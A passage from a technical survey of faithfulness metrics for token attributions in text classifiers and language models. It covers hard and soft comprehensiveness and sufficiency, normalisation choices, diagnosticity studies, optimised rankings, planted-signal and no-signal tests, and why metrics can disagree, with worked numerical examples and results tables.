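The full text has a confidence of 0.9 and the empty text 0.5, so the null difference is 0.4 and S(∅) is 0.6. In the sufficiency test, the average confidence is 0.5 + 0.30 = 0.80, a loss of 0.10, so sufficiency is 0.90 and Soft-NS is (0.90 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.75. In the comprehensiveness test, the average confidence is 0.60, a loss of 0.30, so Soft-NC is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The two scores are equal because the effects of the tokens are additive.

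The table shows averages, but a single mask might keep eight or ten of the numbers for "great", so the experimenter should average over several masks. Real classifiers also may not respond in proportion to the amount blanked. If a word has its full effect at half strength, as in the earlier gradient example, a score of 0.5 roughly preserves that effect in both tests, which improves Soft-NS and worsens Soft-NC.

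Zhao and Aletras also tried adding random noise to the embeddings and weakening the attention to each token. Both worked less well than the mask, perhaps because they were sensitive to settings such as the amount of noise.

### What replaces k

Soft erasure has no cutoff, so the average attribution score determines how much of the text each test keeps. In the example, the average is 0.43, so the sufficiency test keeps 43 per cent of the embedding numbers and the comprehensiveness test blanks 43 per cent.

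Halving every score gives 0.45, 0.15 and 0.05. This leaves the token order and every top-k result unchanged, but Soft-NS and Soft-NC both fall from 0.75 to 0.375. An attribution could also give every token a score of 1. The sufficiency test would then keep the whole text, and the comprehensiveness test would blank all of it. Both scores would be 1 for any classifier with a positive null difference, even though the attribution contains no information about which tokens mattered. The hard normalised scores also reach 1 when the rationale is the whole text, but a fixed k prevents this.

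The formulas use attribution scores as probabilities. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1, but gradient times input and integrated gradients can produce scores below 0 or above 1, so researchers have to convert them first. Suppose a gradient method gives "great", "fun" and "film" raw scores of 3, 1 and −1. Softmax, one of the conversions below, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to 1.

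| Conversion | great | fun | film | Average | Soft-NS and Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max (lowest score becomes 0, highest becomes 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| Negative scores set to 0, then divided by the largest | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.833 |
| Absolute values, divided by the largest | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.833 |
| Negative scores set to 0, then divided by the sum | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.625 |
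| Softmax | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.679 |
| Softmax, after dividing the raw scores by 10 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.384 |

The same attribution of the same prediction can therefore score anywhere from 0.38 to 0.88. The last two rows differ only in the scale of the raw scores, which can easily change by accident. For a single-logit classifier with a confidence of 0.9, for example, using gradients of the probability instead of the logit multiplies every raw score by 0.09, which changes the softmax scores about as much as in the table.

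Scaling the attribution scores to sum to 1 causes trouble in long texts. The average attribution score is then 1 divided by the number of tokens, which is 5 per cent for 20 tokens and 0.2 per cent for 500. Regardless of text length, the sufficiency test keeps only one token's worth of embedding values, and the comprehensiveness test blanks only that much. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can therefore both be close to 0 even for an excellent attribution.

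Min-max scaling avoids this, but one extreme score, perhaps for a comma, can push all the others towards 0. It also gives weight to irrelevant tokens when some scores are negative. With raw scores of 3, 0 and −3, the middle token gets 0.5, so the sufficiency test keeps half of it. Taking absolute values would give the third token a score of 1, so the test would keep all of it even though it counts against the prediction.

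A news example from Zhao and Aletras may show the effect of the average score. For an article about the American softball team in Athens, integrated gradients gave all the tokens similar importance. Its hard comprehensiveness score was 0.186, close to the 0.194 for a random attribution. Soft-NC was 0.997 for integrated gradients and 0.003 for the random attribution, and Soft-NS was 0.962 and 0.315, respectively. Zhao and Aletras count this as a success for the soft scores. But an attribution whose converted scores were all close to 1 would also get two soft scores near 1, whether or not it was faithful.

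### Soft scores for generated text

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted the soft scores to models that generate text. The next token could serve as the class, but they found that the probability of any one token was too sensitive when the model chooses from a large vocabulary. The adapted scores therefore compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens, using the Hellinger distance:

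H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √(Σ_v (√P_v − √Q_v)²)

P and Q are the distributions before and after blanking, and v runs over the vocabulary. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. With H_∅ for the distance produced by an empty input, the scores become:

Soft-NS = max(0, H_∅ − H_keep) / H_∅

Soft-NC = H_remove / H_∅

Soft-NC can now exceed 1, because a partly blanked text may change the output more than an empty one does. ReAGent, the attribution method introduced in the same paper, replaces random sets of words and observes the change in the output. It applies a softmax at the end, so its scores add up to 1. Prompts in one of the paper's datasets average 36 tokens, which makes the average score below 3 per cent.

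*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) takes the logarithm of each soft score's ratio to a random baseline and reports the sum of the two as its main result. The sum hides how much the two scores differ. On short factual prompts, across five gradient-based methods and six language models, Soft-NS was worse than random in 24 of the 30 combinations, while Soft-NC was better than random in 29. For gradient times input on the smallest Qwen model, a Soft-NS of −0.54 and a Soft-NC of 0.75 add up to 0.21. A low average attribution score would normally reduce both measures, so it does not explain this split.

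### Controlling how much text remains

In their 2026 paper on decoder-only language models, Huang and Chan argue that soft scores can reward a method for keeping more text instead of ranking it better. Their remedy raises every attribution score to a power α, chosen separately for each attribution so that the average reaches a target π:

(1/n) × Σ a_i^α = π

They call the resulting scores π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. At a given π, every method keeps the same expected number of words in the sufficiency test and loses the same expected number in the comprehensiveness test. They repeat the tests for π from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, with 15 random masks at each step, and report the area under the curve. Each mask keeps or blanks a token's entire embedding, so the altered texts again lose complete words.

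The power transformation corrects the average score but does not remove every effect of scale. In the three-token example, a target of 0.5 turns the original scores into 0.92, 0.40 and 0.17, and the halved scores into 0.73, 0.47 and 0.30. The first set scores 0.79 and the second 0.66, a smaller gap than the original one between 0.75 and 0.375, even though the order of the tokens is the same in both. Squaring all the scores would make no difference, because a different α cancels it out.

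Huang and Chan tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on three classification datasets (IMDb, SST-2 and BoolQ) and two generation tasks. In TellMeWhy, the model answers questions about short stories, and in WikiBio it continues biographies. The methods included DeepLIFT, which compares neuron activations with those on a reference input, and Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing a token's representation. They also introduced Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. The results for Llama on IMDb show that the control matters.

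| Attribution | Expected words kept, original scores | Soft-NS | π-Soft-NS | Soft-NC | π-Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 | 0.004 | 0.433 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 | 0.006 | 0.404 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 | 0.006 | 0.402 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 | 0.005 | 0.410 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 | 0.006 | 0.399 |
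| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 | 0.004 | 0.420 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 | 0.013 | 0.437 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 | 0.005 | 0.412 |

On Soft-NS, random scores came second because they kept the most text. When the amount of text kept was controlled, they came last, and attention and Value Zeroing moved from the two lowest places to the two highest. The evidence that the amount of text drives the scores is weaker for Soft-NC, where random scores blanked 80 words on average but did no better than integrated gradients, which blanked 18. On π-Soft-NC, which controls for the amount, random scores still beat all four gradient-based methods from earlier work.

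The averages over all five datasets are as follows.

| Attribution | Llama, π-Soft-NS | Llama, π-Soft-NC | Mistral, π-Soft-NS | Mistral, π-Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
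| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

Every method beats random scores on π-Soft-NS, but several do not on π-Soft-NC. Grad-ELLM has the best π-Soft-NC for both models, though its lead on Mistral is only 0.003. Its lead on Llama depends on BoolQ, where it scored 2.398, far above the values on the other datasets. It would come fourth if the average covered only the other four datasets. Huang and Chan also chose how many network layers Grad-ELLM uses for each model and dataset by comparing these π-Soft scores, which gave it an advantage. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it led attention on π-Soft-NC by 0.420 to 0.416, while attention had the best π-Soft-NS.

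The choice of π affects the results, much as the choice of k did. For Llama on SST-2, most methods beat random scores on π-Soft-NS only when π was between about 0.5 and 0.65. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the model needs that much context to do the task or whether the attributions put the top words in the wrong order.

### Hard and soft scores side by side

*Disagreeing Rationales* reports both kinds of score for about ten differently trained hate-speech classifiers on each of two datasets, one English and one Portuguese. It uses attention weights as the attribution and multiplies each embedding by its attribution score, or by one minus that score, without a random mask.

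The correlation between hard and soft comprehensiveness was 0.41 on the English data and 0.01 on the Portuguese data. The correlation between hard and soft sufficiency was negative on both, at −0.46 for English and −0.21 for Portuguese. On the English data, the classifier with the worst hard sufficiency (0.293) had the best soft sufficiency (0.092), where lower is better for both. Ten classifiers are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, and differences between the classifiers affect both scores. Still, these results don't support treating a soft score as a more precise version of the hard one.

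Huang and Chan also ran a hard deletion test, removing the top-ranked tokens 5 per cent at a time and recording how often the predicted label changed. For Llama on IMDb, Value Zeroing, attention and Grad-ELLM were the best three methods on both deletion and π-Soft-NC. On BoolQ, random scores came last on deletion but beat attention and Value Zeroing on π-Soft-NC. In the reverse test, which adds the top-ranked tokens first, Grad-ELLM beat only ReAGent and random scores on average. Huang and Chan attribute this result to Grad-ELLM's evenly spread scores, since small errors can easily reorder tokens with similar scores.

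*When Explainability Meets Privacy* computes hard and soft scores for four attribution methods but publishes only a composite that also includes the classifier's accuracy, so readers cannot check whether the hard and soft scores agree. The composite treats lower soft sufficiency as better, which is correct if soft sufficiency is measured as a plain loss of confidence but would favor the worst attributions if it were measured as Soft-NS.

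## Do the scores identify faithful attributions?

Rationale length, odd inputs and the classifier's default answer all affect comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, but faithful attributions could still score better most of the time. Checking this requires attributions that researchers know or can reasonably presume to be faithful, which are rarely available for ordinary classifiers. Researchers have therefore compared real attributions with random ones, searched for the rankings with the best possible scores, and trained classifiers on data where they controlled which words carried the signal.

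### Diagnosticity

Chan and colleagues began with an example in which two metrics disagreed. They used four methods to explain one prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME had the worst sufficiency of the four but the best result on the other metric, the share of tokens that must be removed, starting with the top-ranked, before the predicted label changes. Word omission, which scores a token by how much confidence falls without it, had the best sufficiency but the worst result on the other metric.

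To choose between metrics, they proposed diagnosticity. Let u and v be two explanations of the same prediction. The diagnosticity of a metric F is:

D(F) = P(F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

Nobody can be certain which of two explanations is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues used pairs in which one, u, is very probably more faithful than the other, v. For v, they gave every token a random score between 0 and 1. For u, they used a method picked at random from LIME, word omission, two versions of the plain gradient and two of integrated gradients (IG). They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of model (BERT or a CNN, an older, smaller kind of network) and dataset (SST, IMDB or AG News). The table gives averages over the three datasets.

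| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of scores with confidence | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of tokens removed before the label flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Label flip after removing the top token | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

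Monotonicity measures whether confidence rises steadily as tokens are added back to the text, from least to most important. It had higher diagnosticity than both comprehensiveness and sufficiency on SST with either model, and on IMDB with the CNN. Chan and colleagues recommend always using comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but the main advantage of these scores over monotonicity is that they need five model runs instead of one per token.

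Choosing at random would give 50 per cent if there were no ties. Comprehensiveness reached 76.7 per cent, so it failed to score the real attribution higher in almost a quarter of the pairs. Averages over thousands of texts can still be useful with that many errors, but a good score for a single text is weak evidence that its attribution is faithful.

The 8.1 per cent for the top-token flip has a different cause. Removing one token rarely changes the label, so both explanations usually tie at 0, which counts as a failure.

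### What beating random scores proves

The test relies on real attributions being more faithful than random ones. Chan and colleagues proved that if this fails with a probability of at most ε, the measured diagnosticity is within ε of the true value, but they had to assume that ε is small. If a tenth of the real attributions were less faithful than their random partners, a perfect metric would score only 90 per cent. When a metric rates a random attribution higher, the test can't show whether the metric or the real attribution was wrong.

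Random scores are also easy to distinguish from real attributions, because they are as likely to rank "that" above "amazingly" as below it. A metric that rewarded sentiment words, or overlap with human highlights, could often give them lower marks without running the classifier. High diagnosticity therefore doesn't show that a metric measures faithfulness rather than plausibility. It also doesn't show that the metric can rank two real attribution methods, which is what researchers mostly use these scores for.

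Two of the six attribution methods also resemble the metrics being tested. Word omission scores each token by its comprehensiveness as a one-token rationale, and LIME learns from altered copies of the text. Together they supplied about a third of the pairs. Chan and colleagues suggested that future work use a stricter test, with a model such as linear regression, whose weights provide a faithful explanation.

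In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replace the random partner with a plausible alternative. They test metrics for explanations written in ordinary language by editing a language model's knowledge to produce two versions, one with Berlin as the capital of France and the other with London. Both versions answer that Paris is not the capital, but for different reasons, so each version's explanation is unfaithful to the other. All the metrics they tested often failed to beat a random baseline in this comparison. They did not test token rationales, so the result is not direct evidence about comprehensiveness or sufficiency, but it suggests that an easy comparison can make a metric look better than it is.

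### Lower figures for the same scores

Zhao and Aletras also measured diagnosticity in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, which introduced soft erasure. Their results for the hard scores were much lower.

| Metric | SST | Evidence Inference | AG News | MultiRC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard comprehensiveness | 0.409 | 0.315 | 0.416 | 0.434 | 0.394 |
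| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.431 | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.406 | 0.529 |
| Hard sufficiency | 0.384 | 0.344 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.349 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.467 | 0.560 | 0.294 | 0.527 | 0.462 |

Both studies averaged the hard scores over the same five percentages, but Zhao and Aletras used the clipped and normalised versions, two different datasets, and every pair instead of a sample. They computed attributions with attention, attention scaled by its gradient, gradient times input, IG and DeepLIFT, but not LIME or word omission.

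The missing erasure-based methods cannot account for the whole gap. Even if LIME and word omission had won every one of their pairs in the earlier study, the four gradient versions would still have averaged about 63 per cent on comprehensiveness and 57 per cent on sufficiency for BERT on SST. For the same kind of model and dataset, Zhao and Aletras report 0.535 and 0.437 for IG, and 0.394 and 0.324 for gradient times input.

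Ties may partly explain why some diagnosticity figures fall below 0.5. With clipping, two attributions tie if neither lowers the classifier's confidence at any cut. When the null difference is 0, the normalised scores are undefined, and assigning them a fixed value would make every pair for that text a tie. If 40 per cent of pairs tied and the real attribution scored better in two-thirds of the others, diagnosticity would be 0.40. The published averages do not separate ties from wins for random attributions, so a figure below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that random attributions scored better more often than real ones.

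Zhao and Aletras give an example of what they consider a weakness of hard comprehensiveness. In a medical abstract, the top fifth of tokens under DeepLIFT repeated the drug name "aliskiren" and several prepositions, while the random rationale covered more varied words and scored higher, 0.853 against 0.813. But a rationale full of repeated prepositions may be a poor explanation. The example can't show whether the metric or the rationale is at fault, because the result counts against the metric only if DeepLIFT is assumed to be the more faithful of the two.

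Soft erasure raised average diagnosticity, but only soft comprehensiveness averaged above 0.5, and only slightly. The results also varied surprisingly little across the five attribution methods, given that each ranks tokens differently. On AG News, diagnosticity ranged from 0.640 to 0.658 for soft comprehensiveness and from 0.283 to 0.302 for soft sufficiency. A factor the methods share on each dataset, such as the classifier's response to partly blanked embeddings, may determine the outcome of many comparisons.

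Diagnosticity also changes with k. On SST and AG News, it rose and then fell as the hard rationales got longer. Zhao and Aletras suggest that it fell because a long random rationale contains enough information to be hard to outscore. On MultiRC, the normalised scores were higher at 30 per cent of the text than at 20 per cent, but diagnosticity was lower. The k with the best faithfulness scores can therefore be one at which the scores distinguish random explanations less reliably.

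### Searching for the best-scoring ranking

Zhou and Shah asked why anyone who accepts a metric as the measure of a good explanation would use LIME or gradients. The metric is computed from only the classifier, the text and the ranking, so a computer can search for the ranking that scores best. Some metrics don't require this search. For example, word omission already gives the best possible result on the top-token flip, because the word it ranks first is the one whose removal changes the output most.

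One study subtracted the ERASER sufficiency score from the comprehensiveness score, with both averaged over every step. It used beam search to find a token ranking with a high difference, as Edin and colleagues later did to find the limits for Normalized AOPC. The classifier was a RoBERTa model trained on SST-2, and the test sentences averaged 19 words.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
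|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Word omission | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Plain gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Removing a random set of words leaves another random set, so over all steps the two scores have the same expected value, and the random ranking's difference is close to 0.

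The search produced the best average on each score, so on these sentences improving one score did not require giving up much of the other. Keeping 100 candidate orderings took 4.37 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME's 4.75. Keeping only one took 0.38 seconds and still reached a difference of 0.697.

When a search optimises a score directly, beating other methods on that score is not by itself evidence of faithfulness, because the search would win on any target it could optimise. Hsia and colleagues showed how a wrapper around a classifier can inflate the scores without changing the explanations, whereas the search changes the explanation and leaves the classifier as it is. The optimised ranking might score well because of the particular formula, or because of quirks in how the classifier responds to sentences with missing tokens.

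Zhou and Shah first checked four other metrics. Removing words in the order given by the optimised ranking flipped the label after the smallest share of words, 25.2 per cent against 28.1 for LIME. Removing only its top word flipped the label in 25.0 per cent of cases, close to the best possible 26.4. Its ranks correlated less well than LIME's with the effect of removing each word alone, at 0.438 against 0.527. Random rankings scored best on the fourth metric, which tracks whether confidence rises as words are added back. Zhou and Shah attribute that result to a fundamental flaw in the metric.

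These checks assume that erasing tokens is a reliable guide to faithfulness, which is what they are meant to test. The label-flip metric uses the same shortened texts as comprehensiveness, so doing well on both is not independent evidence of faithfulness. The results show only that the ranking did not depend on one formula.

Zhou and Shah also tested whether the optimised ranking depends on one exact order. The search could rank a word too high because it matters in a single odd fragment of the sentence, and a slight reordering would then ruin the score. They added random noise to each word's position in the ranking, with a standard deviation of up to 4 places. The optimised ranking lost comprehensiveness slightly faster than the others but still scored best at the highest noise level, so it probably does not depend on one exact order. The test would not reveal a classifier that reacts strangely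 to sentence fragments in general, since nearby rankings would benefit from the same reaction.

### Planted words

A planted signal gives researchers something to compare with a ranking that does not depend on the metric. Zhou and Shah first assigned random labels to the SST sentences, so that the original words no longer predicted anything. They then changed the sentences in one of three ways to match the new labels:

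- **Short additions** put a word such as "terrible" or "excellent" at the beginning or end.
- **Long additions** put in a whole sentence, such as "Not worth the money!"
- **Replacements** changed common words throughout. For example, "a", "an" and "the" all became "a" for one label and "the" for the other. On average, this changed 27 per cent of the words.

Words were planted in both labels' sentences in the symmetric version, and in only one label's sentences in the asymmetric version. A classifier trained on such data can beat chance only by using the planted signal. Precision in the table is the share of signal words that appear in the top n of the ranking, where n is the number of signal words.

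| Ranking | Short, symmetric | Short, asymmetric | Long, symmetric | Long, asymmetric | Replacement, symmetric | Replacement, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Word omission | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
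| Plain gradient | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The optimised ranking found every short addition and clearly outperformed the other methods on asymmetric long additions. Removing the planted sentence in the asymmetric case turns the text into a normal example of the other class, so the classifier's confidence falls sharply and the right words get a high comprehensiveness score. In the symmetric versions, removing the signal leaves a text with no evidence for either class. Confidence is then less likely to fall, and other methods did as well or better. Whether a high score identifies the right words therefore depends partly on how the classifier responds to text with the evidence removed.

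The results for the two gradient methods are less encouraging, because IG's large lead on comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not carry over to finding a known signal. On the ordinary SST model, IG's combined score was more than twice that of the plain gradient (0.481 against 0.218). On the planted data, the plain gradient had higher precision in five of the six settings. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since the classifiers were different.

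A faithful ranking can have low precision, especially when the added text is long. A classifier may need only "worth" and "money" to recognise a planted sentence, and a faithful ranking would then put the sentence's other words lower. The researchers know which words they added, but not how many of them the classifier uses.

Zhou and Shah value tests in which researchers plant a signal and withhold its location from the explanation method, because nobody can optimise an explanation for such a test directly. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use no such hidden information. But planted-signal tests cover only the kinds of signal that someone can plant.

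Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a more realistic design in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They trained GPT-2 to classify reviews after inserting one actor's name into a small number of positive training reviews and another's into negative ones, together 0.3 per cent of the training set. Accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84 per cent with the original names to 54 per cent with the name tied to negative reviews. On negative test reviews, the name tied to positive ones cut accuracy from 70 to 33 per cent. These classifiers still used the rest of the review, unlike those that could rely only on a planted word.

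Swapping one name for another also leaves a natural sentence, so it avoids much of the trouble caused by deleting words. Eshuijs and colleagues supported this approach with evidence from inside the network. They took a review with a neutral name and copied in selected internal values from a run with the name tied to negative reviews. On positive reviews, this reproduced 11.0 points of a 19.5-point fall in accuracy. They use the dataset to compare IG, LIME and a new attribution based on attention heads. The dataset could also be used to test the metrics. Where swapping the name flips the label, a good metric should rate an attribution as better if it ranks the name near the top.

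According to Eshuijs and colleagues, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, the earlier study with artificial cue words, found that the success of each attribution method varied with the type of shortcut and depended heavily on the method's settings. This is a reason to be cautious about any single test with planted shortcuts.

### Texts with no signal

Researchers can also train a classifier on data with nothing to learn. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) gave random labels to artificial sequences of 20 tokens. One dataset mixed full stops and commas, another used "table", "the" and full stops, and a third put various punctuation marks in random order. They trained BERT and ModernBERT ten times on each dataset, with 8,000 training examples. As intended, the classifiers performed at about chance level.

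If an attribution method has no positional bias, its top-ranked token should be equally likely to appear anywhere in the sequence. Kamp and colleagues measured the distance from that even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. For BERT, the distance was 0.39 to 0.53 for the plain gradient and 0.11 to 0.23 for IG across the three datasets. For ModernBERT on the full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.66, with a strong bias toward the start of the sequence.

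Kamp and colleagues then checked whether comprehensiveness and sufficiency would detect this bias on the punctuation data, using the top token as the rationale. All six attribution methods scored between −0.07 and 0.01 on both measures. The plain gradient, which strongly favored certain positions in BERT, scored 0.00 on both, as did several less biased methods. They conclude that the scores cannot detect such biases when the classifier has failed to learn its task.

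A sufficiency of 0, normally an excellent score, here means only that the classifier was about as uncertain given one token as given the full sequence. Comprehensiveness is more useful as a warning, because a value of 0 correctly indicates that the chosen token did not drive the prediction. Kamp and colleagues suggest using near-zero results on both scores to check the classifier rather than the attribution.

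The evidence is weaker if the scores measure changes in the probability of the true label, as the paper describes them. If the labels are random and balanced, gains and losses in that probability cancel out on average, so the scores would be near 0 whatever the classifier does. With 1,000 test texts and ten training runs, the −0.07 is hard to explain this way, so the calculation may have used the predicted label instead. Reporting the average size of the changes, without their signs, would settle the question.

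A classifier that has learned nothing is also an unusual case. Kamp and colleagues recommend testing models that have only partly learned a task, and they expect the scores to be partly reliable for these models.

### When metrics disagree

Metrics can disagree even if every measurement is exact. The 2026 proof by Shanklin and colleagues covers infidelity as well as comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Infidelity measures the error in attribution scores as predictions of how much the output will change, so lower is better. In their example, it is the average squared difference between each word's attribution score and the fall in confidence when only that word is removed.

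The example uses the four-word model from earlier, in which removing words 1 to 4 individually lowers confidence by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The proof compares three attributions, each with its two highest-scoring words as the rationale. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the results are:

| Attribution | Scores for words 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
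| X | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Y | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| Z | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

A different attribution scores best on each metric. X predicts the effect of every single removal exactly, so its infidelity is 0, but its rationale scores worst on the other two metrics. Z has the best comprehensiveness because removing its two words leaves only X's weak pair.

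Infidelity also depends on the sizes of the attribution scores, while the other two metrics depend only on their order. Doubling all of X's scores would raise its infidelity from 0 to 0.099, the worst of the three, without changing its sufficiency or comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues view infidelity as a test of whether an attribution correctly predicts the effects of removing words, which is a different kind of claim from the two behind comprehensiveness and sufficiency. An explanation is faithful only if its claim is accurate, but the word "faithful" doesn't specify which claim that is. They think the explanation's purpose has to determine it.

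They illustrate this with letters that tell people why a lender refused them credit. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The lender wants to name two reasons. A Shapley calculation gives the first two factors 2 each, so the lender names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting an error in the applicant's credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor the lender named.

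The two ERASER ideas lead to different letters for this score. Late payments and inquiries are the best pair of reasons by sufficiency, because they alone account for 5.5 of the 9.5 points. Late payments with either the short history or the heavy credit use are the best pair by comprehensiveness, because removing both reasons takes away 7 points. The letter based on comprehensiveness would be more useful to an applicant looking for mistakes to correct.

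Others think experiments can settle which metric to use. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they are diagnostic and need little compute, and Zhao and Aletras argue for soft erasure because it has higher diagnosticity. Shanklin and colleagues reply that a reliable measurement can still measure the wrong thing for a given purpose. The lender cannot use diagnosticity to choose which letter to send, because X, Y and Z might all beat random scores on most texts.

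Experiments can still rule out some metrics. Zhou and Shah found one on which random rankings beat every real method, so it isn't a useful test for any purpose. Researchers can also compare different ways of testing the same claim. For example, to test whether certain words are enough for a prediction, they can either delete the other words or replace them with infilled text. The argument for using several metrics is strongest when they are well-made tests of different claims.

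The proof shows that reversals are possible, but not how often they occur. On short film-review sentences, the beam search found rankings with better average comprehensiveness and sufficiency than any competing method, so the conflict may often be small there. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* reports infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency for six models, but on only seven prompts, which is too few to estimate how common reversals are.

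Shanklin and colleagues analyse only criteria that, like comprehensiveness and sufficiency, judge an explanation by the model's outputs for altered inputs. They acknowledge a rival view that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation actually follows it. Evidence like the copied internal values in the actor experiment bears directly on faithfulness in this sense, while comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores give only indirect evidence of it.

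Zhou and Shah would judge explanations by whether they help people with a task, such as finding a misleading cue before a model is deployed. This would avoid the need to choose among erasure metrics, but an explanation can be useful without being faithful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system of random highlights.
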